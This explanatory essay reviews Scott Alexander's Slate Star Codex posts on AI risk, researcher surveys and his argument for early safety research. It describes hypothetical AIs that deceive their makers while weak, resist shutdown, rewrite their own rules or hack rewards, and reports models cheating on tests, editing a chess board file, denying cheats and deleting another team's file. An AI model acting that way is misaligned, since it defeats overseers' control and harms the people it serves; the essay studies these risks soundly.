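# Slate Star Codex's writing on AI risk, 2015 to 2017

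## Who wrote these posts, and were AI researchers worried in 2015?

The American psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote the blog Slate Star Codex from 2013 to 2020 and replaced it in 2021 with Astral Codex Ten, which he still writes. Between 2015 and 2017 he argued on Slate Star Codex that machines much more intelligent than people could be dangerous, and that research on the danger should start at once even if such machines were decades away. His main posts on the subject are "AI Researchers On AI Risk" (May 2015), "No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work" (May 2015), "Should AI Be Open?" (December 2015) and the "Superintelligence FAQ" (September 2016).

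Alexander had no background in computing. When he was invited to a conference on AI in January 2017, he protested that he was unqualified. He recalled in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) that he had never programmed anything more complicated than "Hello, World", a beginner's first exercise. But he had followed the subject since about 2007 and had made his name as a writer on LessWrong, a community site about clear reasoning that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Yudkowsky had also co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley that studied how to keep advanced AI safe, and worry about AI was common on LessWrong from the start.

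Many LessWrong readers followed Alexander to his own blog, where others joined them for his posts on psychiatry, medical statistics and politics. A large share of his readers worked in computing, and some were eminent. At the 2017 conference, the philosopher David Chalmers walked over to Alexander and asked if he wrote Slate Star Codex. Alexander could therefore present a fringe concern to technically minded people who would not have read a MIRI paper.

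The standard statement of the concern was *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Brundage (2015) reviewed it in *Taking superintelligence seriously* as a study of where AI may go and what risks it may bring to civilisation. In this literature, a superintelligence is a mind much more intelligent than any human. Human-level AI is the earlier stage, when a machine can do roughly any mental task a person can. AI alignment, which Alexander usually called "goal alignment", is the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want.

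### The quarrel of 2014 and 2015

Famous people took up the theme of Bostrom's book, which might otherwise have stayed among philosophers. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, said that with AI "we're summoning the demon" and called for some regulatory oversight, both of which The Week's *Bill Gates* quoted. The physicist Stephen Hawking suggested in late 2014 that advanced AI could end the human race. In January 2015 Bill Gates, answering questions on Reddit, put himself "in the camp that is concerned". TechRadar's *Scared of robots* noted, though, that he was more measured than Hawking and expected trouble only some decades after machines had taken over many jobs.

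Musk also gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, to pass on to researchers. This was a large sum for the field. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) puts the budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford at about $1 million a year each.

Journalists pushed back by turning to people who built AI. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) interviewed the founders of the start-up Vicarious; Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook; and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. LeCun and Bengio were pioneers of the neural-network methods behind most recent progress. The article concluded that "genuine" AI researchers did not fear superintelligence creeping up on them. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone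 Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* granted that some researchers were extremely concerned, but placed them "in the extreme minority". Bengio worried more about the public, warning in Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (2015) that "crazy people" who believed the claims of extreme danger might target AI researchers.

Alexander was responding to an article by Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Naam observed that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers and asked what researchers thought. He turned to Michael Littman of Brown University, among others, and Littman's department noted the appearance. *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI* (Polhemus, 2015) quotes Littman as calling dire predictions of computers waking up and turning on people "simply not realistic".

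### Alexander's list

Alexander replied on Slate Star Codex on 22 May 2015. He began by complaining that the standard for taking AI risk seriously kept changing. He wrote that in 2007 people told him to come back when someone other than internet cranks believed in it, and that once Hawking and Gates did, the same people wanted experts in the field. He accused Naam and the magazines of quoting only the same few sceptics, and he listed AI researchers who were concerned about the risk.

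To qualify, a person had to be a senior researcher in AI or machine learning, either a much-cited full professor at a good school or a respected scientist in industry. They also had to have made several strong statements about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". The singularity is the point at which self-improving machines surpass human intelligence. Ten living researchers met these criteria.

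| Researcher | Position, as Alexander gave it | What the quoted passages say |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Berkeley; co-author of the standard AI textbook | AI will probably succeed, with huge risks and huge benefits; control will become central to the field |
| David McAllester | Toyota Technological Institute, Chicago | Machines will inevitably design better machines, an "incredibly dangerous scenario" |
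| Hans Moravec | Formerly Carnegie Mellon; robotics | Machines reach human level by 2040 and then become humanity's heirs, which he welcomes |
| Shane Legg | Co-founder of DeepMind | Human-level AI arrives in the mid-2020s, and the risks start to matter in practice after that |
| Steve Omohundro | Formerly University of Illinois | Advanced AI systems will share basic drives that people must understand to stay safe |
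| Murray Shanahan | Imperial College London | The step from human level to superintelligence could be very fast, and an existential threat |
| Marcus Hutter | Australian National University | An explosion of machine intelligence may come this century |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | University of Lugano | An intelligence explosion may come within decades; Russell's concerns "seem reasonable" |
| Richard Sutton | University of Alberta; reinforcement learning | AIs "will not be under our control", so society needs mechanisms to make it work out well |
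| Andrew Davison | Imperial College London; robot vision | Superhuman AI may be 20 to 30 years off; he is not among the "super-optimistic" |

Alexander also cited two dead pioneers, Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Turing had written that once machine thinking began, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Good, Turing's wartime colleague, had argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and coined the phrase "intelligence explosion" for the result.

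The "and/or" weakens the criteria, because someone who expects a singularity soon satisfies them whether they dread it or look forward to it. Moravec is the clearest example, since he regards intelligent robots as our evolutionary descendants and is content to be succeeded by them. Hutter's passage is a forecast with little about preventing harm. Sutton asks for safeguards but also thinks that "conventional humans will be less important" whatever happens. Schmidhuber and Davison sound uneasy at most. Only the quotations for Russell, McAllester, Legg, Omohundro, Shanahan and, with a reservation, Sutton contain warnings of danger. Even for these six, the evidence is uneven, because Shanahan's entry, like Moravec's, rests on a publisher's blurb from Amazon.

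Half a dozen names are still enough to refute the claim Alexander was attacking, that real AI researchers do not worry about superintelligence. They include someone who co-wrote the field's main textbook and a founder of DeepMind. But they don't show how common the worry was among researchers.

Commenters saw another problem within hours. Harald K pointed out that a surprising number of astrophysicists believe in microbial life on Mars, presumably because people who hope for it are more likely to become astrophysicists. Believers in superintelligence might likewise be more likely to go into AI. Alexander answered that he would accept this argument from anyone who did not also dismiss outsiders as ignorant, "because otherwise you've successfully ruled out ever trusting anyone". Another commenter, Steve Johnson, replied that the two charges are independent, and both groups could be untrustworthy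 for different reasons.

Johnson's logic is right, since Alexander's answer works only against people who demand experts and then reject the ones they get. But Harald K's objection is also weaker than it seems. Self-selection would fill AI with people who think AI will succeed, which could well explain why they predict early dates for it. It explains fear of AI much less well, because people drawn to a field by its promise have every reason to think well of what it produces. The Mars comparison fits Moravec and Hutter, but not Russell, who told colleagues that their life's work might end in disaster.

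Researchers' public statements may also have understated their worry. Russell reported that senior people who had never voiced concern were privately telling him to take the issue seriously. At the 2017 conference, Alexander heard a similar story about a postdoc who studied AI safety in secret because he feared his professor, then discovered that the professor was secretly studying it too. Alexander cautioned, though, that the conference was very effective at making everyone believe that everyone agreed, whether or not they did.

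### Did sceptics and believers really agree?

After giving his list, Alexander said he did not want readers to picture two warring camps. As he read them, sceptics kept making the points that nobody is anywhere near human-level AI and that anyone who demands bans on AI research is "an idiot". He agreed with both points and said the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. Both sides, he said, wanted a few bright people to begin preliminary work and nobody to panic.

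Alexander's best evidence was what prominent sceptics said when pressed. LeCun thought an AI uprising very unlikely and very distant, but wanted people to "design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines". Eric Horvitz of Microsoft did not expect people to lose control of AI, but told an interviewer that even a small chance of it was worth "time and effort". The two sides did not divide over when human-level AI would arrive, either. Alexander cited a poll of AI researchers by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, which he summarised as a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and 90% by 2075. He noted that Bostrom himself and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's departing director, expected it later than that. Muehlhauser also complained that LeCun had said any AI apocalypse was decades off as though someone were disputing it.

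Alexander's first figure is a little early. The abstract of Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, puts the even chance at "around 2040-2050". Alexander later pointed out that the sample included people from conferences on the philosophy of AI and on artificial general intelligence, and that the most mainstream group, from a list of 100 leading researchers, said 2050. This doesn't weaken his argument, because he only had to show that dates were not the issue.

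Future of Life Institute (2015) summarised the post two days later, concluding that researchers agree "hype is bad and research into potential risks is good", which few people in any field would dispute. But researchers disagreed about whether the problem existed in the form Bostrom described. At one panel that the Future of Life Institute reported on, LeCun said he could see no reason to build self-preservation into a machine, whereas Bostrom's point was that a machine might come to protect itself without anyone building that in. Legg argued at the same panel for starting safety research early so that the field could develop around it. Alexander conceded part of this disagreement near the end of his post. He wrote that researchers differed seriously on whether they could deal with the problem when they came to it or whether AI might pass from below human level to far above it too fast for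 that, and he saw little sign that most of them had understood the second possibility.

### What the surveys found

Quotations could not settle how many researchers thought what. Katja Grace, who led the research group AI Impacts, said so in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (2017): a good collection of them shows that worry is no longer fringe, but readers also need to know how many names there are in total, and how big. Grace and colleagues had just supplied better evidence. They approached 1,634 experts from major AI conferences and got 352 replies, and in June 2017 Slate Star Codex went through the results, which were then the newest of their kind. (Alexander disclosed at the end that Grace was his girlfriend.)

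The experts had no firm opinion on dates, and their answers depended on how the question was worded. They gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2062. When the question was about every *occupation*, which is nearly the same thing, they gave an even chance by 2139. They also expected the automation of AI research to take about eighty years, longer than any other job on the list. Alexander wondered whether they did so out of vanity or because it was the one job whose difficulty they knew at first hand. Nine years later, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

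The survey included a question about Russell's argument that a highly capable AI with badly chosen goals could be dangerous. Seventy per cent of respondents called this at least a moderately important problem, and 5% ranked it among the most important in the field. But 63% thought that working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, while about 8% thought it more valuable. Forty-seven per cent wanted society to give safety research more priority, 41% about the same and 11% less.

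These numbers support Alexander's claim in the 2015 post that only a minority of researchers dismissed the risk outright. He wrote that people who say real AI researchers don't believe in safety research "are now just empirically wrong". The numbers also support the magazines on a point he had played down, that most researchers did not think the matter pressing. The supposed consensus holds up because it called for so little safety research. Researchers who wanted "about the same" amount in 2017 were still supporting work by a few bright people.

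Alexander thought the respondents were inconsistent. Half gave at least a 10% chance of above-human AI within ten years, about 40% thought the intelligence-explosion argument more likely right than wrong, and 70% accepted Russell's point. Multiplying the three shares, he estimated that 14% of experts believed AI might be soon, explosive and hostile, yet only 5% ranked the problem among the field's most important. He assumed that the three beliefs were unrelated, which he admitted he could not check. He also counted anyone who gave a 10% chance as believing that AI "might be soon". His broader observation, that many experts accepted each step of the argument but did not act as if they had, is more convincing. He compared them to people who keep buying luxuries even though they agree that the poor need the money more.

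He hoped the next survey would show a majority for more safety research, and it did. AI Impacts has repeated the survey several times, and in the 2022 round the share was 69%. In the third round, half the respondents gave extinction or something similar a probability of 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking for such a number already promotes the idea. A differently worded University College London poll of 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 had more positive results. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9% the reverse. Opinion was more cautious by November 2026, at least in the survey Sandle (2026) described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, where more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

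### The question of bans

That last finding bears on the sentence in the 2015 post that has aged worst, the one about idiots who demand bans. The description was fair when Alexander wrote it, because none of the institutes he named was campaigning for a ban, and even Musk had asked only for oversight. But the agreement depended on both sides thinking there was plenty of time, which let LeCun be relaxed about precautions and the worriers be relaxed about bans.

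As the time shrank, leaders of the movement changed their minds. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the largest AI systems. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Bengio signed it, as did Russell, the first name on Alexander's list, though Russell said it was not a ban in the usual sense. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Bengio and other prominent scientists warned that automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. By November 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which had found so little controversy in 2015, had published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless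 race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), which attacked one of the main AI companies for trying to build AI that improves its own design.

A ban on superintelligence is narrower than the "bans on AI research" that Alexander had in mind, so someone could support the first while mocking the second. The difference is shrinking, though. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and also pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). It has not become law, and its sponsors are politicians rather than leaders of the movement Alexander was describing. *Pacing the Frontier* asks for much less than a ban. Its signatories want the US government to back an international effort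 to develop the means of slowing AI research, in case they are needed.

Alexander's views also changed, though more slowly than Yudkowsky's. In "Why Not Slow AI Progress?", published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2022, he took the question seriously. He compared the friendly relations between AI companies and safety researchers to a world in which oil firms and environmentalists formed one happy "fossil fuel community". He also explained that the movement had held back because a campaign might turn AI researchers against safety work and might give the lead to less careful companies or to China. In 2025 he co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the group was proposing to delay superintelligence until 2040.

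## Why did he think superintelligence was dangerous, and why start work decades early?

A commenter on Alexander's list of worried researchers asked him for the short version of the argument. Alexander answered in five steps, which he defended later that month in "No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work" on Slate Star Codex. His confidence in each is in brackets:

1. If humanity doesn't destroy itself first, it will eventually create human-level AI (over 95%).
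2. Progress will then continue until AI is far above the human level (over 95%).
3. Such an AI will eventually overpower humanity, so our existence will depend on its goals matching ours (over 95%).
4. People can do useful research now on getting the goals right (about 50%).
5. They should start now, because it is unwise to wait for a clear and present need (about 50%).

Alexander did not multiply these figures. If the steps are independent, the probability that all five hold is 0.95³ × 0.5², or about 21%. They probably aren't independent, since anyone who thinks useful research is possible today has some reason to start it today. If the fifth step followed automatically from the fourth, the probability would be about 43%.

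He thought odds like these were good enough to justify looking into the problem. The first three steps, which are near-certain, imply that humanity will go extinct "or worse" unless somebody solves alignment, and looking into the problem cost very little. He pointed out that the boxer Floyd Mayweather had just earned ten times as much from a single fight as the world had ever spent on AI risk.

A 21% chance is far larger than the vanishingly small probability in Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. Alexander expected readers to object that his argument was similar. A better objection is that the 21% doesn't account for how much the research would help. The fourth step requires only that research improve our chances, and Alexander never estimated by how much.

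### How a harmless order could go wrong

Alexander mostly assumed the danger in the 2015 post and explained it sixteen months later in the *Superintelligence FAQ*, loosely adapted from Bostrom's book. Suppose programmers want a superintelligence to cure cancer. They can't spell out every step, because if they knew the steps they could cure cancer themselves. They have to give the machine a final goal and some way of choosing between plans, such as preferring the one that removes the most cancer, soonest, with the greatest certainty. By those standards, launching the world's nuclear missiles is a better plan than medical research, because killing everyone would end cancer. People immediately reject that plan because they weigh thousands of other considerations without noticing, but the programmers haven't given the machine any of those considerations.

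Alexander thought a superintelligence would be clever enough to know what people meant by the goals they gave it, but that knowing this would not make it care. Similarly, people know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and they use contraception anyway.

His other example is a goal with no obvious connection to harm. A machine has a year to calculate as many digits of pi as it can, and its own hardware can calculate a trillion in that time. It could instead spend a month trying to take over TaihuLight, then the world's fastest supercomputer and 200 times faster than its own hardware. If it succeeded, it could calculate about 183 trillion digits in the remaining eleven months. The attempt would be worthwhile at any chance of success above about one in 180, even if failure meant getting no digits at all. By the same reasoning, it could calculate more digits if it controlled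 every computer in the world, and more again if it controlled the civilisation that builds them.

Steve Omohundro, one of the researchers on Alexander's list, had generalised this point, arguing that machines with very different final goals will share a few subgoals: to survive, to keep their present goals and to gain power. LeCun overlooked this in his remark about self-preservation. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not calculate them afterwards.

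Alexander expected the easy remedies to fail. A superintelligence would resist being switched off. If its makers told it to cure cancer without killing anyone, it would treat the rule against killing as an obstacle and rewrite itself to remove the rule, or build a copy of itself without it. A stricter rule against causing any death, even indirectly, would prevent it from curing cancer at all, because one of the million people it saved would probably go on to murder someone. If its makers told it to do whatever its programmer wanted, it might find it easier to change the programmer's wishes than to cure cancer. They could lock it in a cave, but it would be useless until they acted on its advice, for instance by injecting its cancer drug into millions of people. Alexander thought a real solution would probably be a machine that shared human morality, which philosophers have never been able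 to define.

These arguments are strongest for a machine that maximises one quantity and has no other source of judgement. A later commenter on LessWrong's copy of the FAQ objected that such warnings assumed reinforcement learning (training by reward) was the only way to make an intelligent machine. Today's leading models learn from vast amounts of human writing before developers train them by reward. They pick up much of the common sense that Alexander's machine lacked, so they respond to a request to help cure cancer by discussing medicine.

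But AI models do not always obey rules they appear to understand. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 leading models a set of cybersecurity puzzles and told them to solve these legitimately. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some of the remaining cheating had shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the testing system, and the warnings made four models cheat more. This is loophole-hunting of the kind Alexander described. But plain instructions eliminated about three-quarters of the cheating, which is more than readers of the FAQ would have expected. This result doesn't refute him, because he was writing about machines that are better than people at finding loopholes.

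The other weak point is the claim that a superintelligence would overpower humanity. One commenter on the 2015 post objected that this would involve many problems nobody can solve by thinking hard, and that luck matters most in large affairs. The FAQ contains a reply of sorts. People control lions through intelligence alone, Hitler took over much of a continent largely by persuasion, and the unknown inventor of Bitcoin turned one internet forum post into a fortune of billions. But Hitler and Bitcoin's inventor are rare successes among many ambitious people who failed. Their success shows that a clever mind with few resources *can* gain enormous power, but not that it has a 95% chance of doing so.

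### What could anyone usefully do in 2015?

Most of the commenters who disagreed with Alexander accepted the danger but doubted that anyone could do anything about it yet. They compared the problem to computer hacking. If Alan Turing had tried to prevent hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to lock their punch cards in a box where German spies couldn't read them. They thought AI risk research in 2015 might later look just as silly.

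"Maybe," Alexander replied. He had philosophical work in mind, and said nobody was proposing to write the code for a machine of 2075. The work was to find out what kinds of problems would affect whole classes of minds, however engineers eventually built them, and he gave three examples.

In wireheading, people with electrodes in certain parts of the brain press a button thousands of times an hour to stimulate those parts, and lose interest in everything else. An AI rewarded for each cancer it cures might likewise find where its reward is stored and enter the largest number its memory can hold. It might then take over the world's computers to get more memory, so that it could store a larger number.

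An AI that chooses by multiplying the size of each outcome by its probability would be vulnerable to Pascal's Wager. Someone with no power could control it by threatening something terrible enough. If the AI gives the threat a one-in-a-billion chance of being real, it will obey whenever the threatened harm is more than a billion times worse than obeying. People dismiss such threats, but nobody knows exactly how, so nobody knows how to build the same resistance into a machine.

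He thought a superintelligence could be dangerous because it might take its orders literally. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A robot that took this literally might overthrow the government to ban cigarettes, or keep everyone in suspended animation forever.

Alexander argued that these problems were not obvious, but somebody had discovered them, and each suggested research that could begin at once. One example was studying why a person can understand wireheading without wanting an electrode in their own brain. He compared starting this research early to learning the theory of relativity long before anyone needs a fast spaceship.

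This answers the Turing objection well, but only where the early thinkers guess correctly how the machines will work. Alexander said he would be very surprised if future AI used neither reinforcement learning nor formal decision-making. Reinforcement learning did become central, and wireheading is one of a family of problems that developers now face daily. The Pascal problem has mattered much less, because today's models do not choose actions by multiplying explicit probabilities and payoffs.

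### Could researchers wait and test the machines?

Alexander argued against leaving the work to later researchers, even though they would know far more about the machines. His first reason was that their experiments might mislead them. An AI told to make peace might start as a skilled negotiator because a mind with human abilities has no better option, but it would have other options if it later controlled a few thousand nuclear weapons. Bostrom called this sudden change a treacherous turn.

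An AI could seem safe while weak and become dangerous once stronger without any deceit, but Alexander's FAQ also described a deliberate version. In it, a pi-calculating machine of human-level ability works out that if it tried to seize more computers now, its makers would stop it and reprogram it. So it calculates quietly and reassures them until they make it stronger. While it is weak, it behaves just like a safe machine.

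Alexander expected wireheading to follow this pattern. He wrote on Slate Star Codex that animals never evolved a defence against heroin, because until recently none of them was clever enough to make it. Dog-level AIs would not learn to hack their own rewards, and even human-level ones might not manage it. AIs would work very well at both levels and "then suddenly blow up at the superhuman level".

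Alexander's own evidence already counted against this. He recalled hearing about a program that wrote code by trial and error and kept whatever a scoring function rated highly. It ended up with code that changed the score itself to an absurdly high number. He couldn't find the source, but if the story is true, a program far less intelligent than a dog had hacked its own reward. A blind search can find a way to raise its score without understanding the scoring function.

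Models well short of superintelligence now regularly game their tests. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a simple case. The research group Palisade told OpenAI's model o3 to win against a chess engine it had no hope of beating, and in 88% of its runs o3 hacked the game, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst result, at 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using.

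All this is reward hacking in the broad sense of scoring well by a route the designers didn't intend. Wireheading is the narrower case in which an AI rewrites its own reward. o3 falsified the position on a chessboard, but it didn't change the reward signal used to train it. So the evidence shows that Alexander expected the broader problem to appear much later than it did, but it is little help in predicting when AIs will start wireheading.

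The early arrival of this failure is partly good news, since developers can study it while they can still correct it. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% suggests that some of them have learned how. But a model could score low either because it has stopped cheating or because it has learned when somebody is checking, which is the difficulty Alexander described. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Denying a cheat afterwards is still a much milder deception than hiding a plan for years.

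Catching a cheat may not stop the cheating either. Vaid (2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. In them, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected it. The habit also carried over to new problems. On a new task with no examples, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen none.

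### How much warning would there be?

Alexander's second reason for starting early was that there might be no time to experiment. AI could go from below human level to far above it over many decades (a soft takeoff) or in days to months (a hard takeoff). The FAQ compares two imaginary scales of intelligence, with AI gaining two points a year on both.

| AI as intelligent as | Score on first scale | Year | Score on second scale | Year |
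|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rat | 10 | 2020 | 30 | 2020 |
| A chimpanzee | 30 | 2035 | 60 | 2035 |
| A "village idiot" | 60 | 2050 | 90 | 2050 |
| An average person | 100 | 2070 | 98 | 2054 |
| Einstein | 200 | 2120 | 100 | 2055 |

AI takes 70 years to get from the village idiot to Einstein on the first scale and five on the second. The technology improves at the same rate on both, so the difference comes entirely from how far apart each scale places a dull person and a brilliant one. (At two points a year, the first step on the first scale should take ten years instead of fifteen, but the error doesn't affect the rest.)

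Alexander favoured the second scale, following an argument by Yudkowsky. Evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like animals to chimpanzees and only about five million to get from there to people, whereas Einstein was a product of ordinary human variation. Alexander also cited the board game Go. In 1997 the best program beat an eleven-year-old who had given it a large head start, and in 2016 a program beat one of the best players in the world. But Go is a poor example for his case, because the programs' play was within the range of human ability for all nineteen years.

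Better evidence against him existed before he wrote the FAQ. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, showed that chess programs took about four decades to get from beating beginners to beating the world champion. In Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (August 2017), Alexander accepted that she had a case, called her data "overall very convincing" and considered several explanations. Human brains may be so badly suited to chess that weak players use hardly any of their capacity. Computers may be superhuman at some parts of a task and hopeless at others, averaging out to human level. Or people may be so far above other animals that even the distance between an ordinary person and Einstein is huge.

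Alexander thought the last of these fitted the data best. It reassured him that AI would take a long time to cross such a wide range, but he worried that evolution had covered an enormous distance very quickly. This suggested that intelligence is easy to scale up once a basic design exists, much as one can enlarge a hydrogen bomb by adding hydrogen. He had similarly suggested in 2015 that the first AI as clever as a rat might need little more than extra processing power to become as clever as a person. This was one of his better guesses, since much of the progress in language models since 2017 has come from training similar designs with far more data and computing power.

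The speed of that progress would have surprised him in 2016, when he wrote in the FAQ that no AI could pass a first-grade reading test. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #196*. Alexander had used that achievement to illustrate a hard takeoff, in which an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has proved the hypothesis by 1 February. AI took about ten years to go from failing a reading test to proving the hypothesis, which is far too slow for a hard takeoff but decades ahead of either scale in the FAQ.

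AI progressed faster in mathematics. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. Three years later they were solving problems that had defeated the best mathematicians. There, the five-year scale that Alexander had come to doubt was closer to the truth than the seventy-year one. Other abilities have lagged, and Patel grants that there is little evidence yet of AI asking profound new questions, so no single scale fits every ability.

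### The arithmetic of self-improvement

The most alarming case in the FAQ is recursive self-improvement. Alexander imagined an AI that makes forty breakthroughs a year in AI research, or one about every nine days, and works 10% faster after each. If every wait is a tenth shorter than the one before, the waits add up to

9.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 9.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) ≈ 91 days.

An AI that starts on 1 January therefore makes infinitely many breakthroughs by early April. Alexander's own dates are close to this, since he has it making one every second by the night of 29 March. He called the growth exponential, but it is faster than that, because exponential growth would still be finite on any date. He acknowledged that in practice the process would stop at some physical limit.

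Alexander didn't mention that his example assumes every breakthrough is as easy to find as the last. If each one took 11% more work instead, the added work would cancel out the AI's gain in speed, which is a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and every breakthrough would still take nine days. The AI would go on making forty breakthroughs a year, and the explosion that the example reaches in three months would never happen. If the difficulty rose any faster than that, progress would slow down.

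There is now some evidence on which is nearer the truth. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the evaluators saw no strong diminishing returns so far. So the rising difficulty of research has not yet cancelled the speed-up, but a doubling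 falls far short of a breakthrough every second.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave more than 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep making research more efficient with a fixed supply of computer chips or the gains will soon run out. In Alexander's example, this is the question of whether the difficulty rises by more or less than 11%.

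Alexander's last reason for starting early, independent of the arguments above, was that hard problems tend to take longer than expected. Philosophers had worked on Pascal's Wager for 345 years without finding a general solution, and in 1956 the founders of AI research had allowed two months for teaching computers to understand language. The survey he cited left about 25 years until human-level AI. There may have been less time than he thought, since Patel now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

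## Why did he object to OpenAI's plan to share its work, and did OpenAI listen?

A group of technologists and investors who shared some of Alexander's fears launched OpenAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, on 11 December 2015. Its co-chairs were Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. The journalist Steven Levy interviewed them and reported in *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking Over* (2015) that OpenAI would make its results public and its patents free to use.

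Musk told Levy that OpenAI wanted AI to be widespread and that many AIs were probably better than a few. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, but said it would "just be open source and useable by everyone", not only by a company like Google. Levy asked whether that would help a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most people are good and together contain the bad ones. He said many AIs would restrain the occasional villain in the same way, but nothing could restrain a single AI a billion times more powerful than everything else.

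Alexander replied six days later in the Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* He thought Levy and the founders were wrong to focus on who would "use" a superintelligence, "as if it were a microwave or something". Alexander wrote that if Dr. Evil could get one to do what he wanted, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because somebody would have worked out how to control it.

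### The bomb in every household

The post opens with a parable based on H. G. Wells, who predicted atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. In the parable, some powerful people in 1920 worry that the first country with the bomb will rule the world. They start their own research project and learn that bombs need uranium, which is so rare that one country could control the supply. So they invent a bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T Ford, but a slight mistake in building it blows up the whole hemisphere. They mail the instructions to every household in the world, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

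Alexander imagined a race between two AI developers. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and he will test his for as long as necessary. Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves years, so Dr. Amoral would win a fair race. Humanity's hope is that the best researchers will see the danger and join Dr. Good, giving him a long enough lead to do his testing. But if Dr. Good publishes everything he learns, he has no lead, because Dr. Amoral can download the designs and run them on a supercomputer while Dr. Good is still testing. Openness therefore lets "the most careless person in the world" decide how fast AI advances.

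This conclusion depends on how fast AI would progress and how hard it would be to control. Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan made sense if progress was slow and control was easy. His reasons for expecting a hard takeoff and a difficult control problem were much the same as in his other posts. The four possible combinations look like this:

| Progress to superintelligence | Control | Effect of sharing everything, according to Alexander |
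|---|---|---|
| Slow | Easy | Nobody can gain too much power by owning the only AI |
| Fast | Easy | Dr. Evil gets a weapon before any government can react |
| Fast | Hard | The most careless developer releases something nobody can control |
| Slow | Hard | He did not discuss this case |

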